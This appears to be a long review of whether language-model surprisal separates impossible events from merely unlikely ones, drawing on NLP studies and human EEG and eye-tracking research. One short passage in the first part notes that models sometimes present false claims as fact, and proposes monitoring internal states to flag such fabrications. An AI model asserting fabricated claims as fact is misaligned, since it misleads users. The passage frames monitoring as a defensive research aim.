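# Whether language model surprisal separates impossible claims from merely unlikely ones

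## What is surprisal, and what makes a claim impossible and not just unlikely?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word that could follow. Surprisal uses that probability to measure how unexpected a word is. Psychologists of language use it to predict how long readers will dwell on a word, and newer research tests whether it also reflects knowledge about the world. For example, chilling a drink using snow is unusual but possible, while chilling one using fire is impossible. Both phrases are rare in text, so both should have high surprisal. Whether a model's surprisal values, or the computation that produces them, distinguish the impossible phrase from the unlikely one is an open question.

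### From words to sentences

For a word w that follows a context c, surprisal is the negative logarithm of the word's probability:

S(w | c) = −log P(w | c)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each extra bit corresponds to half the probability. A word to which the model assigns a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits. A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, and a probability of about one in a thousand gives 10.

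By the chain rule, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, traces this treatment of language to Claude Shannon's work of 1951. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words. For example, if the first word of a two-word text has probability 1/2 and the second, given the first, has probability 1/4, the text has probability 1/8 and a surprisal of 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

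In practice, models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token adds to the total surprisal. A long sentence therefore has more surprisal than a short one, almost regardless of what it describes. To account for length, some researchers compare only closely matched sentences, and others average over tokens, which gives 1.5 bits in the small example.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models give every string of words a probability above zero, and that they need to because real users write all sorts of odd and faulty things. If a model instead gave every impossible claim a probability of zero, the surprisal of those claims would be infinite, which would separate them from merely unlikely ones. Since no string gets a probability of zero, impossibility can show up in surprisal only as a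 higher number, if it shows up at all.

### Four kinds of event

*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) sorts descriptions of events into four categories and tests both people and language models on the distinction between impossible and unlikely events.

| Category | What it means | Chilling a drink using... | Baking a cake inside... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | possible and common | ice | an oven |
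| Improbable | possible but uncommon | snow | an airfryer |
| Impossible | against the laws of nature, yet imaginable | fire | a freezer |
| Inconceivable | a clash of concepts that fits no possible world | yesterday | a sigh |

Physically, fire can't cool a drink because it heats things, but one can still picture a fairy tale in which a flame cools a glass of water. Cooling a drink with "yesterday" is impossible even to picture, because a day is not something anyone can apply to a drink.

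Linguists describe the second kind of failure using selectional restrictions, which are requirements that a verb places on the things it combines with. For instance, whoever buys something has to be animate. Hu, Sosa and Ullman illustrate the difference with a pair of sentences adapted from earlier reading research. "The hamster lifted the refrigerator" conflicts with what we know about hamsters and weight, while "The hamster entertained the refrigerator" breaks a restriction on the verb, since only something with a mind can be entertained. Giving a lifeless thing a role that only a living one can fill is called an animacy violation.

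Philosophers call such sentences category mistakes and disagree about what is wrong with them. *Category Mistakes Electrified* (Mankowitz, 2023) reviews the main positions, using examples such as "The red number is divisible by three". Noam Chomsky thinks the fault is syntactic, because "red" requires a noun that is not abstract. Lappin thinks it is semantic, because the sentence has no truth value in any possible world. Magidor thinks the sentence is meaningful but odd because one of its presuppositions fails. Mankowitz argues that, given recordings of brain activity, defenders of all these positions must either drop the assumption that category mistakes share one distinctive defect or accept that such recordings cannot test their theories in the way they might hope.

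Whether the inconceivable differs from the impossible in kind or only in degree matters more for surprisal. Hu, Sosa and Ullman compare a difference in kind to a type error in programming. A program for square roots returns an answer for 45 but stops with an error on the word "dog", and the mind may reject "yesterday" in the same way, before considering its likelihood. On the rival view, all the categories lie on a single scale of probability, with improbable events at perhaps one in a hundred, impossible ones at one in a million and inconceivable ones at one in a trillion. Surprisal is also a single scale, so if the rival view is right, a good enough estimate of probability would sort the categories by itself. If the difference is one of kind, surprisal could still correlate with it, but only because people happen to write about the two at different rates.

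The categories are also less clearly separated than they appear in the table. *Shades of Zero* classifies "washing your hair with a rainbow" as impossible, but one could equally argue that "wash" requires a liquid, so the phrase violates a selectional restriction. And a charitable listener might interpret a cake baked inside a freezer as something like a tiramisu.

### One sentence, two labels

Other researchers draw the line elsewhere, so the same sentence can get different labels. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) calls the field's stock example, "The laptop bought the teacher", impossible. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reuses the same collection of sentences but calls this one inconceivable. A second collection includes animacy violations such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the stamp". *Not quite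 Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) calls these violations impossible, while *Is This Just Fantasy?* calls them inconceivable.

A finding that models can tell the possible from the impossible may rest entirely on animacy violations, in which a lifeless thing takes a living one's role. Michaelov and colleagues note that several earlier studies of event possibility drew all their impossible sentences from this type, as does their own. A model could pass such a test by learning which nouns usually come with "bought", without any knowledge that freezers do not bake cakes. Kauf and colleagues suggest sentences that would probe further, such as "She gave birth to her mother", or a claim that ten coin tosses produced twelve heads. Both are impossible, but neither involves an animacy violation. Any report of a result about "impossible" sentences should therefore state the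 type of violation.

### Why the probability of a sentence is not the probability of an event

A model learns to predict text, so its probabilities are about text. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues make this explicit. They write the probability of a string s as a sum over every message m that a writer might have had in mind, and over whether the writer expressed it grammatically (g = 1) or made an error (g = 0):

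P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

The last term, P(m), is the chance that someone sets out to express that message. The formula has no term for the chance that the event happens. "He went to the store" is far more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", but that difference has no bearing on how often people named Cordelia go to the store. The probability of the message can even outweigh the effect of grammar. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives higher surprisal to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the faulty "The moon emerge", presumably because Earth has only one moon and people seldom write about several.

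An event can affect a model's probabilities only if somebody thinks it worth mentioning. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) gave the classic account of reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often text describes them. In roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was about fifteen times as frequent as "was on time". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States recorded 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

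In their figures for body parts, eyes appeared about 390 times as often as spleens after "his", "her", "my" or "your". A model based only on these counts would therefore give "spleen" about 8.6 bits more surprisal than "eyes" in that position, though nearly everyone has both.

Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to people's aims when they communicate. Speakers leave out what their listeners already know, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as part of his maxim of quantity, and they favour what their listeners will find interesting. For example, people rarely write "the man with two legs". Writers also hardly ever state that a solid object cannot be in two places at once or that people cannot walk through walls. Facts like these make an event impossible, so a model has to learn them indirectly. Text does contain indirect evidence of unstated facts. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes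 that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.

It is harder to say how much this harms a modern model. Porada cites a 2003 study by Keller and Lapata in which probabilities from web counts correlated with human plausibility judgements at 0.6 for frequent word pairs, but close to zero for infrequent ones. Telling the improbable from the impossible would require distinguishing among rare phrases. Neural language models generalise beyond the phrases they have seen, and earlier work that Kauf and colleagues review found that they partly overcome reporting bias but still reflect it.

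More data may not remove the rest. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images with captions. People caption a photograph "at the game today!" without mentioning that it shows 37 people. The team estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in one collection of billions described a spatial relation visible in the picture. Larger models and datasets did not make up the shortfall in skills such as spatial reasoning and counting, but captions from annotators told to include the missing details did help. These results concern images and a particular set of skills, so they apply to text-only models by analogy at best.

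Fiction, however, can lower the surprisal of impossible events, because the training text includes many stories about things that never happen. Hu, Sosa and Ullman give the opening "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", after which "dragon" is close to certain.

The wording of a sentence changes its score, even when the event it describes stays the same. Kauf and colleagues compared sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" with near-synonyms such as "The instructor purchased the computer". People's plausibility ratings for the two versions correlated at 0.90, while the scores from five language models correlated at between 0.27 and 0.56.

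### Measures and tools

A single sentence's surprisal means little by itself because many things besides plausibility affect it. Researchers usually compare minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, often in one word, such as a cure discovered "by the doctor" and a cure discovered "by the stamp". Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the intended sentence the higher probability, and guessing scores 50%. The comparison cancels only what the two sentences have in common. "Doctor" is also closer in meaning to "cure" than "stamp" is, and a model could give the right sentence the higher probability for that reason alone. Swapping two nouns within a sentence, such as "teacher" and "laptop", avoids part of this problem because both versions contain the same words. Most of these studies use base models, which are trained only to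 predict text and not tuned to follow instructions, so the results reflect what a model can learn from prediction alone.

A harder test pools all the sentences and checks how well their scores separate without pairing. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues found that models chose the grammatical sentence in about 80% of minimal pairs, yet AUROC on the pooled sentences never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Critics of the minimal-pair method take such overlap between the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as evidence that probability is a poor guide to grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reply that their formula predicts the overlap, because unpaired sentences express messages that differ widely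 in probability. This is a fair defence of minimal pairs as a scientific tool, but it offers little to anyone who wants to check claims as a model writes them, because a claim in ordinary text has no matched counterpart to compare it with.

That is one reason to look inside the model. At each layer, a model computes a vector of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those vectors. Lepori and colleagues reason that many factors affect the probability of the next word, so a model might represent the difference between possible and impossible clearly in its hidden states but less clearly in its output.

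Plausible sentences tend to be probable, so a probe for plausibility may be detecting probability instead. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) addresses the same confound in grammar by fitting probes on low-probability grammatical sentences and high-probability ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then do no better than chance on new sentences.

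A signal that separates impossible claims from unlikely ones could be useful in practice. Language models sometimes present false or unsupported claims as fact, in the same fluent prose as everything else. If a model's internal states distinguished impossible claims even as it wrote them, a monitor might be able to use those states to warn of the model's fabrications.

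## How do people react to impossible and unlikely statements as they read?

A reader's brain responds differently to a word that doesn't fit its sentence than to one that does, within half a second of reaching the word. Psychologists have recorded this response with electrodes for more than forty years, and have also tracked readers' eye movements. Their results bear on whether impossible statements differ from unlikely ones in kind or only in degree. If people run a separate check for sentences that could not be true, they should react to those sentences in a different way, or at a different time, than they do to odd ones. Impossible sentences should instead produce a stronger version of the same reaction if people have only a graded sense of what to expect.

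Few of these experiments deliberately test events that are impossible but easy to imagine, such as chilling a drink with fire. Most compare unlikely or false sentences with sentences that break a selectional restriction, such as a sentence about a man blackmailing spaghetti.

### What researchers measure

Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined electrical fields of large groups of active neurons. The recording from a single sentence is mostly noise, so researchers show each person dozens of sentences of one type, usually at two words a second, and average the voltage in the second or so after the critical word. The resulting wave is called an event-related potential, and its peaks and troughs measure a few microvolts (millionths of a volt).

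The N400 is a negative peak in that wave about 400 milliseconds after a word. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it using sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". Almost every word produces an N400, which is smaller when the context has prepared the reader for the word. Even a sentence that makes sense can produce a large N400 if it ends on an unexpected word, as in Mankowitz's example "The bill was due at the end of the hour". In another of her examples, the words in coherent passages, such as one about washing clothes, produced larger N400s when people read the passages without their titles.

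Some researchers attribute the N400 to the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory, others to the effort of fitting that meaning into the sentence, and a hybrid view attributes it to both. *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* describes evidence that a word's predictability affects the N400 before its plausibility does, although both effects fall within the N400's time window.

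The wave may turn positive from about 600 milliseconds, and researchers distinguish two late positivities by where on the head they are strongest. The posterior positivity, or P600, appears over the back of the head. It first became known as a response to grammatical errors, and researchers usually interpret it as a sign that the reader has hit a problem and is going back over the sentence. The frontal positivity appears towards the front, mainly on the left, after words that are unexpected but make sense. Most researchers think it reflects the effort of giving up a wrong prediction. The terminology is inconsistent, and *Co‐Registered Eye‐Movements and Brain Potentials Reveal Multiple Effects of Context* lists five names for the posterior wave alone.

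In eye-tracking studies, people read whole sentences at their own speed. First fixation duration is how long the eyes stay where they first land on a word, and researchers treat it as an early measure, close to when the reader recognises the word. Regressions, which are jumps back to earlier text, come later and suggest that the reader is trying to repair an interpretation. Self-paced reading is a cheaper method in which people press a key to reveal each word, but delays often appear a word or two after the word that caused them.

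### White trains and sour trains

In 2004 Peter Hagoort and colleagues compared reactions to false and nonsensical sentences. Participants read that Dutch trains are "yellow", "white" or "sour" and very crowded. Dutch trains are yellow, so "white" makes the sentence false, although a railway could paint its trains white. "Sour" breaks a selectional restriction, because trains have no taste. Mankowitz reports that both words produced a larger N400 than "yellow". The two effects started and peaked at the same time, and the effect for "sour" was only slightly larger. Dudschig and colleagues later found much the same when they kept the final word constant and varied the subject, using sentences in which zebras, ladybirds or journeys "are stripy".

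Hagoort and colleagues concluded that the brain draws on word meanings and world knowledge at the same time. Martin, Garcia and colleagues (2014), in *From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds*, suspected that Hagoort's sentences had hidden a difference between falsehood and nonsense. Some of the sentences allowed only one word, as in "The fall of the Berlin Wall reunited Germany". On average, 49% of people asked to complete the sentences gave the correct word. Any other word would break a strong expectation, and the response to that might mask a smaller difference between falsehood and nonsense.

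Martin and colleagues therefore wrote sentences with many acceptable completions, in which only about 9% of people supplied the correct word. Eighteen English speakers read sentences such as "In a jewellery store one can buy bracelets and rings", with "croissants" or "brains" sometimes replacing "bracelets". Afterwards the participants judged the true and false sentences, and the researchers classified each sentence by the reader's own answer.

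Brain responses to the nonsense words diverged from responses to the correct words after about 150 milliseconds, and responses to the false words did so only after about 350. In the N400 window, all three types differed, with the largest response to nonsense words and the smallest to correct words. Martin and colleagues concluded that readers access literal meaning about 200 milliseconds before they access facts about the world.

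The materials make this hard to interpret as an early check on selectional restrictions. "Everest is a studious and tall mountain" certainly breaks one, but buying brains at a jeweller's does not, since someone could sell brains. The false sentences mostly described things that could have been true, such as the Beatles being lawyers. The materials therefore contrast false sentences with a mixture of nonsensical and extremely odd ones.

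Another result counts against a specific check. In about 10% of trials, the reader did not know whether the sentence was true. These sentences contained no clash of concepts, yet the early part of the wave shrank about as much as it did for nonsense. This is weak evidence, with only 11 such trials per person, but it suggests that the early response may reflect having nothing in memory to compare the sentence with. Martin and colleagues also concede that their false words were closer in meaning to the context than their nonsense words, which could explain the difference in the N400, though they doubt that it explains the earlier difference.

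### Blackmailing the spaghetti

Eye-tracking provides better evidence for an early check. Rayner and colleagues (2004) compared implausible events with impossible ones, such as inflating a carrot, and Warren and McConnell (2007) did the same with sentences about cooking and other everyday tasks. Paczynski and Kuperberg (2012) describe the later study in *Multiple influences of semantic memory on sentence processing*. In the plausible sentence, a man "used a strainer to drain the thin spaghetti yesterday evening". In the unlikely one, he used a blow-dryer to dry the spaghetti, and in the impossible one, he used a photo to blackmail it.

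The impossible version lengthened readers' first fixations on the critical words, while the unlikely version lengthened the time they spent on regressions. Only the impossible version continued to disrupt reading after the word "spaghetti". Warren and McConnell suggested that readers may consult a verb's selectional restrictions before general knowledge. Alternatively, readers may have both kinds of information at once but prioritize the coarse distinction between living and nonliving things.

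A graded account explains the longer first fixations more simply. "Blackmail the thin spaghetti" is surely a far less expected string of words than "dry the thin spaghetti", and the stronger a violation is, the sooner it may affect reading. This account does not explain as easily why the unlikely sentences affected a different measure.

### After the N400

The late positivities should be more likely to reveal a difference in kind, because a wave at a different location on the scalp suggests a different process. DeLong, Quante and Kutas (2014) tested 24 students with stories such as one in which children building a snowman use coal for his eyes and then a carrot, a banana or a groan for his nose. The banana, which is unexpected but could serve as a nose, produced a frontal positivity, while the groan produced a posterior one.

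That experiment did not distinguish the impossible from the very implausible. In *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading*, Quante, Bölte and Zwitserlood (2018) repeated it in German with this distinction added. They wrote 150 short stories, each with an expected noun, an unexpected but plausible noun and an absurd noun. In one, a doctor puts a woman's broken leg in a cast, a wheelchair or a bird. Eight people rated how plausible each story was and, separately, whether it was possible in real life. By the second rating, 105 of the absurd stories were impossible and 45 were possible. In one of the 45, a woman with a very small room saves space by buying a pig at a hardware store.

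The average voltages of 32 readers, in microvolts, were as follows. A lower number in the first column means a larger N400.

| Noun | N400 | Posterior positivity | Frontal positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected (cast) | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Unexpected but plausible (wheelchair) | −1.54 | 1.38 | 1.91 |
| Absurd but possible (pig) | −3.01 | 2.95 | 1.96 |
| Impossible (bird) | −2.82 | 3.16 | 1.33 |

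The bottom two rows do not differ significantly in either the N400 or the posterior positivity (p = 0.48 for both). Quante and colleagues had set out to test Gina Kuperberg's influential suggestion that the posterior positivity appears when a reader cannot arrive at any possible meaning. Their result contradicts it, because the pig sentence has a possible meaning and still produced the positivity.

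The frontal positivity differed between possible and impossible nouns by 0.63 microvolts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Quante and colleagues nevertheless describe it as some evidence that the brain treats the two differently. Their follow-up regression undermines this interpretation. It included plausibility, possibility and several properties of the words, but only word length had a reliable effect, and the nouns in the possible stories were longer on average.

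The study is also weaker on this comparison than on the others. Each participant saw only 12 to 17 of the stories labeled possible, and those stories had an average rating of only 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the two sets were almost equally implausible (1.11 and 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 5), so this is the closest the literature comes to testing impossibility with implausibility held constant, and the study found no reliable difference.

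Paczynski and Kuperberg had reached the opposite conclusion about the posterior positivity. They wrote 120 scenarios, including one in which a pianist plays while a guitarist strums the bass. Other versions replaced the guitarist with a drummer, a gravedigger, a drum or a coffin. A drummer or a gravedigger is unlikely to strum the bass but could, while a drum or a coffin is inanimate and so creates an animacy violation. Of these four, only the drummer and the drum are related to music, so Paczynski and Kuperberg could vary semantic relatedness separately from the type of violation. They confirmed the relatedness with a statistical measure based on how words are used in a large body of text.

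Among living agents, the N400 was much smaller for words related to the context, like "drummer", than for unrelated words like "gravedigger". Among inanimate agents, relatedness made no difference, so the musical context did not reduce the N400 for "drum". The animacy violations also produced a posterior positivity, whether or not the word was related to the context. Paczynski and Kuperberg attribute this positivity to the impossibility of the event. They infer that the brain distinguishes a verb's animacy requirement from more detailed knowledge of who does what. However, Vega-Mendoza and colleagues reused the design in 2021 and did not find that animacy takes priority.

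The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A drummer could easily pick up a bass, but buying a pig to save space is very unlikely. If the posterior positivity depends on how implausible an event is, or appears once an event is too implausible to make sense of, then the sentences about pigs, birds and coffins would produce it and those about drummers would not. Greene, Brothers and colleagues (2020), in *The Time-Course of Predictability and Plausibility Effects during Discourse Comprehension*, treated it as an open question whether the wave grows with implausibility or occurs only when readers at first take a word to be impossible. The task also matters. Paczynski and Kuperberg asked participants to judge every sentence, and they cite earlier work in which animacy violations produced a smaller posterior positivity when people simply read.

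Some animacy violations barely affect the N400. In an experiment by Kuperberg and colleagues that Mankowitz discusses, the verb in "For breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam" produced a posterior positivity but no significant N400 effect. The verb in "For breakfast the boys would only bury toast and jam" did produce an N400 effect, although boys can bury toast. Someone looking only at the N400 would therefore have detected the odd sentence and missed the impossible one. One explanation is that "eat" fits so well with breakfast and eggs that readers retrieve it from memory easily. Paczynski and Kuperberg also mention that an early posterior positivity can cancel out a real N400 effect, because the two have opposite signs and overlap on the scalp.

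Brain imaging also points to separate processes. *The Relation between Thematic Role Computing and Semantic Relatedness Processing* summarises a scanning study of similar sentences, in which violations of world knowledge increased activity in part of the left frontal cortex. Animacy violations engaged a wider network that researchers associate with carrying out and understanding actions. But scans are too slow to show which process comes first, and the two types of sentence differ in other ways besides whether the events they describe are possible.

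### When the unlikely takes longer than the impossible

Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke (2026), in *Explaining away the impossible*, found the reverse of the pattern that a single scale of expectation predicts, in which impossible words are the hardest to process. Thirty-eight German speakers read sentences word by word. The same noun could end a predictable sentence, an unpredictable but plausible one or an implausible one. For example, the word for "bicycle" completed sentences about getting more fresh air, travelling to work in the rain, and where a man writes down his thoughts every evening. The implausible sentences violated world knowledge, selectional restrictions or both. After each sentence, participants pressed a button to say whether it was possible or impossible in principle.

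Participants read the implausible nouns about 6% faster than the unpredictable but plausible ones. The gap grew to about 24% at the full stop, which appeared on a screen of its own. Their judgements suggest this was because they could reject clear nonsense at once, while sentences near the boundary between possible and impossible were harder to judge. They called only 0.4% of the implausible sentences possible, but split almost evenly on the unpredictable ones, accepting 58%. A separate group that judged the same sentences without time pressure accepted 84% of the unpredictable ones.

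Results from a surprise memory test followed the same order. Participants recognised 85% of the predictable nouns, 75% of the unpredictable ones and 56% of the implausible ones. The figure for predictable nouns is probably inflated, because participants had already completed the same sentences in an earlier task. Nouns that people had spent more time on were no easier to recognise, so longer exposure does not explain the gap between unpredictable and implausible nouns. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke propose that readers revise their picture of the situation when a word is unlikely but plausible, which leaves a stronger memory, but discard an impossible word without revising anything.

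An earlier study by Haeuser and Kray, which used a similar design without the judgement task, found the opposite. Participants read implausible words more slowly than unpredictable ones and remembered them better. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke attribute the reversal to the task, because people who expect nonsense can dismiss it, while people reading for meaning try to work out what the writer could have intended. The mix of sentences may also have contributed. Half of the filler sentences in the 2026 study were anomalous, so the unlikely but plausible sentences may have stood out. In either case, slow reading alone does not show whether a sentence is impossible or just unusual.

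### How stories change the response

A story can remove the usual response to an animacy violation, which is evidence against the idea that readers check selectional restrictions before anything else. Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006), in *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, played listeners a story in which a peanut sings about a girl he has just met. Listeners then heard either that the peanut was in love or that it was salted. "Salted" produced the larger N400, even though salted peanuts are ordinary and being in love is an animacy violation for a peanut. Sentences such as "The girl comforted the clock" produced the N400 effect typical of an anomaly when heard on their own, but the effect disappeared after a story in which the girl talks to the clock about the clock's depression.

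This is hard to reconcile with a fixed check that uses only the dictionary meanings of words, and easier to reconcile with one that applies to the characters in the story. *Expecting the unexpected* (Jiang and Filik, 2025) points out that, by the critical sentence, the story had made explicit that this peanut behaves like a human being and is no longer food. On that reading, "in love" breaks no restriction and "salted" comes close to breaking one. The experiment shows that a few sentences of fiction can change what counts as a violation, but it doesn't rule out a separate process for detecting violations.

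Other experiments suggest that early disruption sometimes persists in a fictional context. Jiang and Filik review an eye-tracking study by Warren and colleagues in which Harry Potter used a microwave either to heat or to teach some tough bread. Teaching bread still lengthened first fixations, but later measures showed no more trouble with it than with heating bread. Cook and Myers found the opposite in a story about a low-budget film crew whose members all had to take on extra jobs. When an actress called "Action!", readers showed no early disruption but slowed down later. Jiang and Filik attribute the difference to how familiar the fictional world was. But the two studies also tested different violations. Teaching bread breaks a selectional restriction, whereas an actress calling "Action!" is only unusual, so the early disruption appeared in the study where Warren and McConnell's theory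 would predict it.

Readers do not accept everything in a fantasy setting, either. Walsh and colleagues found that impossible events unrelated to the fantasy still slowed readers down. Creer and colleagues found that readers needed some elaboration about unfamiliar fantasy characters before they accepted what those characters did.

Jiang and Filik chose dreams because almost anything can happen in one, without any particular event being required. They asked 52 people to complete stories such as one in which Mary buys fresh meat and vegetables and puts them somewhere. When Mary was describing a dream, people were more willing to write something bizarre, but 85% of their completions were still highly plausible in real life. In a second experiment, 104 people read similar stories in which the food went into either the refrigerator or the wardrobe, which is an improbable place for meat but a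 physically possible one.

Two words after "wardrobe" or "refrigerator", readers were slower on implausible stories (282 milliseconds per word) than on plausible ones (266), whether or not Mary was dreaming. By the last word of the sentence, this pattern had reversed in the dream stories. Readers spent 336 milliseconds on that word after the plausible "refrigerator" and 322 after the implausible "wardrobe", compared with 319 and 330 in the realistic stories. Most of the change came from the plausible sentences, which were read more slowly in the dream stories, as though readers were expecting something odd. The effect was small, but it shows that how much an unlikely event slows readers depends on what they take the text to be, and that a vague cue such as "in her dream" takes longer to work than an explicit story about a singing peanut.

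### One scale or a separate check?

Whether a measure separates the impossible from the unlikely depends on which sentences stand in for each. The table covers the direct comparisons.

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | unlikely act against animacy violation (Warren and McConnell) | longer for the animacy violation |
| Brain response at 150–200 ms | false against nonsensical (Martin and colleagues) | differs, but unknown facts produce a similar response to nonsense |
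| N400 | false against nonsensical (Martin and colleagues) | larger for nonsense |
| N400 | absurd but possible against impossible (Quante and colleagues) | no reliable difference |
| Posterior positivity | unlikely agent against animacy violation (Paczynski and Kuperberg) | only the animacy violation produces it |
| Posterior positivity | absurd but possible against impossible (Quante and colleagues) | no reliable difference |
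| Frontal positivity | absurd but possible against impossible (Quante and colleagues) | no reliable difference |
| Self-paced reading time | unlikely but plausible against implausible (Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke; Haeuser and Kray) | differs, in a direction that depends on the task |

In every comparison in the table that shows a clear separation, the "impossible" sentences were also much less plausible than the others, and often less related to their context. When Quante and colleagues held plausibility nearly constant, the separation disappeared. This favours a graded account of the N400. A result from Chinese also favours it. Chinese places a classifier between a number and a noun, and some classifiers require the noun to refer to a living thing. *Predicting coarse-grained semantic features in language comprehension* reports that after these classifiers, but not after others, a mismatch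 in animacy increased the N400 beyond the effect of a poor fit in meaning. An animacy requirement seems to add to readers' expectations in proportion to how much it narrows them.

A graded scale cannot fully explain readers' reactions, because some reactions rise and then fall as words go from expected to unexpected to impossible. The frontal positivity was strongest for words that were unexpected but possible, and weaker for impossible ones. Reading times in the 2026 study showed the same pattern. Something other than expectation must therefore distinguish words that readers can work into the story from words that they cannot. It could be the attempt to imagine the situation, which succeeds for a banana nose and fails for a groan, rather than a check on selectional restrictions. In that case, the reactions would separate what readers can make sense of from what they cannot, and the pig at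 the hardware store suggests that some possible events would be grouped with the impossible ones.

The evidence for a separate early check therefore comes mainly from eye movements, with some support from Martin and colleagues. The hypothesis remains reasonable. Quante's recordings showed no difference, but electrodes miss many processes in the brain, so this result does not rule it out. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that readers react sooner to an impossible word than to an equally unexpected possible one.

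Researchers usually measure expectation by asking people to complete a sentence and counting how many choose each word. This method cannot establish that unlikely and impossible words are equally unpredictable. Quante and colleagues asked 36 people, so the smallest share above zero that a word could get was one in 36, or about 2.8%, which corresponds to roughly 5 bits of surprisal. A word with a true surprisal of 10 bits and one with 30 bits would both almost certainly score zero, though the first is about a million times as probable. In most of these experiments, the unlikely and the impossible words both scored at or near zero, and researchers could call them equally unpredictable only because the measure could not distinguish them. A language model's surprisal values can quantify differences that no practical survey of readers would detect.

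## Does surprisal separate impossible from unlikely events on average?

On average, language models give impossible events higher surprisal than unlikely ones. Hu, Sosa and Ullman provide the best evidence. They tested five neural language models on events from their four categories, and in every model average surprisal rose in order from probable to inconceivable. An earlier study by Kauf and colleagues mainly compared impossible events with plausible ones, not unlikely ones, so it provides less direct evidence. Both studies rank sentences against each other, and neither provides a surprisal value above which an event is probably impossible.

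### How researchers score a sentence

The simplest score is the summed log-probability of a sentence, which is its total surprisal with the sign reversed. Kauf and colleagues used this score for left-to-right models. It suits their swapped pairs, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", because both versions are the same length.

BERT and RoBERTa, two older models in the study, learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so they do not directly give a probability for a whole sentence. Researchers instead hide one token at a time, record the log-probability that the model gives to the correct token, and add up the results. This method can overestimate the probability of rare words because models split them into pieces. If a model splits "milliner" into "mill" and "iner", for example, "mill" is easy to guess when "iner" is visible. Kauf and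 colleagues therefore also hid the later pieces of a word when scoring an earlier one.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman scored only the ending of each phrase, such as "a freezer" after "baking a cake inside". They averaged surprisal over the ending's tokens instead of adding it up, so that longer endings would not automatically have higher surprisal. Averaging can instead favor longer endings, because the first token of a word often makes the later ones easy to predict. The invented numbers below, in bits, show how the two methods can disagree.

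| Ending | Surprisal of each token | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| an / air / fry / er | 3, 8, 6, 1 | 18 | 4.5 |
| a / freezer | 3, 10 | 13 | 6.5 |

Summing surprisal over tokens makes an airfryer a more surprising place to bake a cake than a freezer, but averaging it reverses the order. Neither method is wrong, but the choice can change which of two similar endings looks less likely.

A third option is to use only the first token of a split word, as *When Context Misleads* (2026) does in its tests of Dutch sentences containing "again" and "too". Here, that would mean comparing "air" with "freezer", although some of the probability of "air" comes from words like "air conditioner".

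Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, object to letting tokens determine the unit of analysis. Many models get their tokens from a compression algorithm, which sets boundaries by how often sequences of letters occur rather than by the structure of the language. GPT-2, for example, splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", while a standard scheme for annotating English splits it into "do" and "n't". Simple rules for regrouping tokens into words also fail, because a comma is part of the number in "1,000" but marks the end of a clause elsewhere. Kiegeland and colleagues recommend choosing the units first, then adding up the probabilities of all the strings that correspond to a sequence of units. The studies in this section all work directly with tokens.

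Another choice is whether to score the full stop. "Chilling a drink using yesterday" is inconceivable as a complete phrase, but it could continue as "yesterday's leftover ice". The probability of "yesterday" covers every possible continuation, including sensible ones like this. Hu, Sosa and Ullman added a full stop to each ending so the score would apply to the complete phrase.

Researchers also have to control for word frequency. "An airfryer" is rarer than "an oven" in almost any context, so it may have higher surprisal for reasons unrelated to baking. Swapping two nouns within a sentence avoids this problem. Researchers can also use every ending in every category; for example, "a freezer" is impossible for baking but ideal for storing ice cream. This does not work for inconceivable endings, because no physical action makes sense with "a sigh" as its location. Hu, Sosa and Ullman instead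 counted how often each ending appears in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens and adjusted for that count.

### Teachers, laptops and nannies

Kauf and colleagues tested five models, ranging from BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT (2023), on 1,215 pairs of sentences. Most of the pairs came from a collection of 391 items, each in an active and a passive version. In 128 of these items, a living thing acts on a lifeless one, and swapping the two nouns usually makes the event impossible, such as a laptop buying a teacher. In another 129, both participants are alive, and the swap makes the event unlikely but possible, as when "The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny". The remaining 134 were controls that are plausible in either order, such as a cheerleader kissing a quarterback.

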